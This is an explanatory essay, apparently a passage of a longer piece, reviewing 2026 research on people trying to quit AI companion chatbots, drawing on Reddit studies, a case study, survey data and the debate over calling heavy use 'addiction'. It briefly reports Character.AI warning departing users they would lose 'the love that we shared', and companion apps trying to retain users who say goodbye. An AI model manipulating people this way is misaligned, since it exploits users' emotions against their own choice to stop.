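People who try to quit without a researcher's help often start by deleting the app. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. In 36 posts, teenagers asked how to quit, and 15 described quitting and coming back. Some had deleted and reinstalled the app many times. They deleted it when they saw clearly how much time it took, and reinstalled it when they felt low.

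*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described themselves as hooked on chatbots. One person reinstalled an app in a doctor's waiting room, used it for 25 minutes until the appointment, then felt guilty and deleted it again. Another had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still couldn't stop.

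Deleting an app does little to prevent someone from using it again, because reinstalling it takes only a minute or two. Deleting the account is a stronger step because the user also loses their characters and conversations. Character.AI has warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", a message one user called manipulative. Companion apps similarly try to keep users who say goodbye.

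The provider can also make a chatbot easier to quit by making it duller. In 17 of the teenagers' posts, users said they had stopped or lost interest because Character.AI had added filters that blocked too much, including hugs in one case. But other users were upset by such changes, and six posts mentioned trying similar sites, as self-excluded gamblers try other places to gamble when licensed casinos turn them away.

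Some people try to change how they use a chatbot instead of giving it up. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a patient in her mid-20s with anxiety and depression, whom Armstrong calls Hailey. Hailey used ChatGPT for about 90% of her work emails and asked it what romantic partners meant by their messages. She also asked it to predict whether graduate schools would accept her. The predictions distressed her, but she struggled to stop asking for them.

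Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter, so she told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers. It sometimes began with a warning that the answer would be hard to read, which made the answer seem more credible to her. She still asked whether it was just trying to please her. Her rule covered the tone of the answers and not her habit of asking for reassurance. An instruction to refuse predictions might have suited her better, though she could have withdrawn it whenever she was anxious. A single case without standard measurements can't show how often such rules fail.

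### Who writes about quitting

The Reddit studies can't show how often people fail to quit. Namvarpour and colleagues found posts by searching for words such as "addict", "quit" and "unhealthy". Someone who deletes an app and forgets about it also has little reason to post.

Suppose 1,000 people delete a chatbot app, and 900 of them stay away. If 1% of those who stay away and 20% of those who return post about it on a forum, the forum will contain nine success stories and 20 accounts of relapse. More than two thirds of the posts will describe a relapse, although only one person in ten relapsed.

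Collecting more posts doesn't solve this problem. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 248,830 Reddit posts for accounts of AI companions and signs of addiction, including an inability to quit. They acknowledge that Reddit may over-represent heavy users and people with extreme experiences. Disruption to daily life came up most often in accounts of chatbots acting as coaches (25%) rather than romantic partners. If that pattern holds outside Reddit, limits designed only for romantic companions would miss many of the people who need them.

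Surveys reach people who don't post online, but they tend to ask about worry rather than attempts to stop. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 39% of AI chatbot users in a May 2026 national poll said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers. Many of these people may never have tried to cut down, and others may have done so easily.

### The dispute over "addiction"

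Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this addiction. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that the label requires convincing evidence of harm, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning, which research on chatbots hasn't provided. By then, researchers had developed at least four questionnaires to measure ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. The paper also warns that treating heavy use as an illness could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

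Shen and colleagues reply that the posts they studied contain examples of real harm, such as neglected schoolwork and repeated failures to quit. In the University of British Columbia article *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior researcher, calls AI addiction a growing problem that some researchers deny. AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis, according to the article.

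Distress after stopping chatbot use isn't enough to establish withdrawal. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reacted with grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, compares to withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, another 2026 paper, points out that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support. People also grieve when a friend moves away, which isn't usually considered withdrawal.

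Inconsistent terms make the research hard to compare. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that some treated "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms while others distinguished them. Namvarpour and colleagues write of "overreliance" instead, and Armstrong of "functional dependence". Most of the 37 studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether loneliness leads to heavy chatbot use or results from it.

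Posts by people who already consider themselves addicted show that some people use chatbots more than they want to and fail to cut down. That is enough to make a commitment device worth trying, though the critics are right that these posts can't establish a new disorder. Whether the problem is called an addiction matters more for deciding what other help people need. Someone who keeps losing sleep and skipping school because of a chatbot may need treatment as well as a stricter limit.

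### Something else to do

Shen and colleagues also looked at what people said had helped them, based on 79 posts and comments in which users rated a strategy they had tried. The researchers distinguished people absorbed in fictional worlds and characters (roleplay), people emotionally attached to a chatbot (companionship), and people who couldn't stop asking a chatbot questions. The third group was too small to compare.

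| Strategy | Times tried | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the habit, often by deleting the app or account | 28 | Helpful in 13 cases, unhelpful in 15 |
| Similar activities without AI, such as writing stories, drawing or gaming | 12 | With hobbies, helpful in 18 of 19 roleplay cases |
| Other hobbies | 8 | See above |
| Making real connections | 7 | Helpful in all 4 companionship cases and none of the 3 roleplay cases |

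The replacements seem to have worked best when they met the same need as the chatbot. One user suggested choosing hobbies to match the characters, so someone whose characters were chefs might take up cooking. People who had talked to a chatbot as a partner or friend benefited from seeing old friends and making new ones.

These ratings are weak evidence, because people may be more likely to recommend a hobby that worked than to report one that didn't. The split for real connections is striking, but it comes from only seven people. If connections helped both types equally, a split this clean would still occur by chance about once in 35 times, and comparing many strategies makes it more likely that at least one will show such a split.

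A plausible reason why replacements would do better than deletion is that deleting an app makes the chatbot harder to reach but leaves the evening empty. In the earlier example, the person stays for the extra hour because, at that moment, it is worth 1.6 points more to them than logging off. If they could log off to call a friend, and the call added 2 points, logging off would be better by 0.4 points, even with the app still on their phone. A persuasive goodbye from the chatbot could reverse so small a difference, but the person hasn't set a limit that it could talk them out of.

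A hobby isn't a commitment device, because people can skip it whenever they like. Arranging on Sunday to call a friend at eleven on Tuesday is closer to one, because cancelling would let the friend down. The friend may also notice a missed call, whereas nobody notices when someone reinstalls an app.

Other people can also set limits that a chatbot doesn't. Armstrong points out that friends and relatives might have realised that constant reassurance was making Hailey more anxious, or would at least have grown tired of giving it. ChatGPT was always available to reassure her. Hailey eventually raised the problem with her therapist, and their conversation helped her see that she had lost confidence more than ability.

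Eighteen of the teenagers' posts described using Character.AI less after making friends, starting a relationship or becoming busy with other things. Not all of these teenagers were deliberately trying to quit, and their lives may have been improving anyway. The deactivation experiment gives better evidence that time away from AI can also lead to more time with people, so each change could reinforce the other. But the participants in that experiment mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and many could ask a relative or colleague instead. Someone who turned to a companion chatbot because they had nobody to talk to may need months to find a friend after deleting it.
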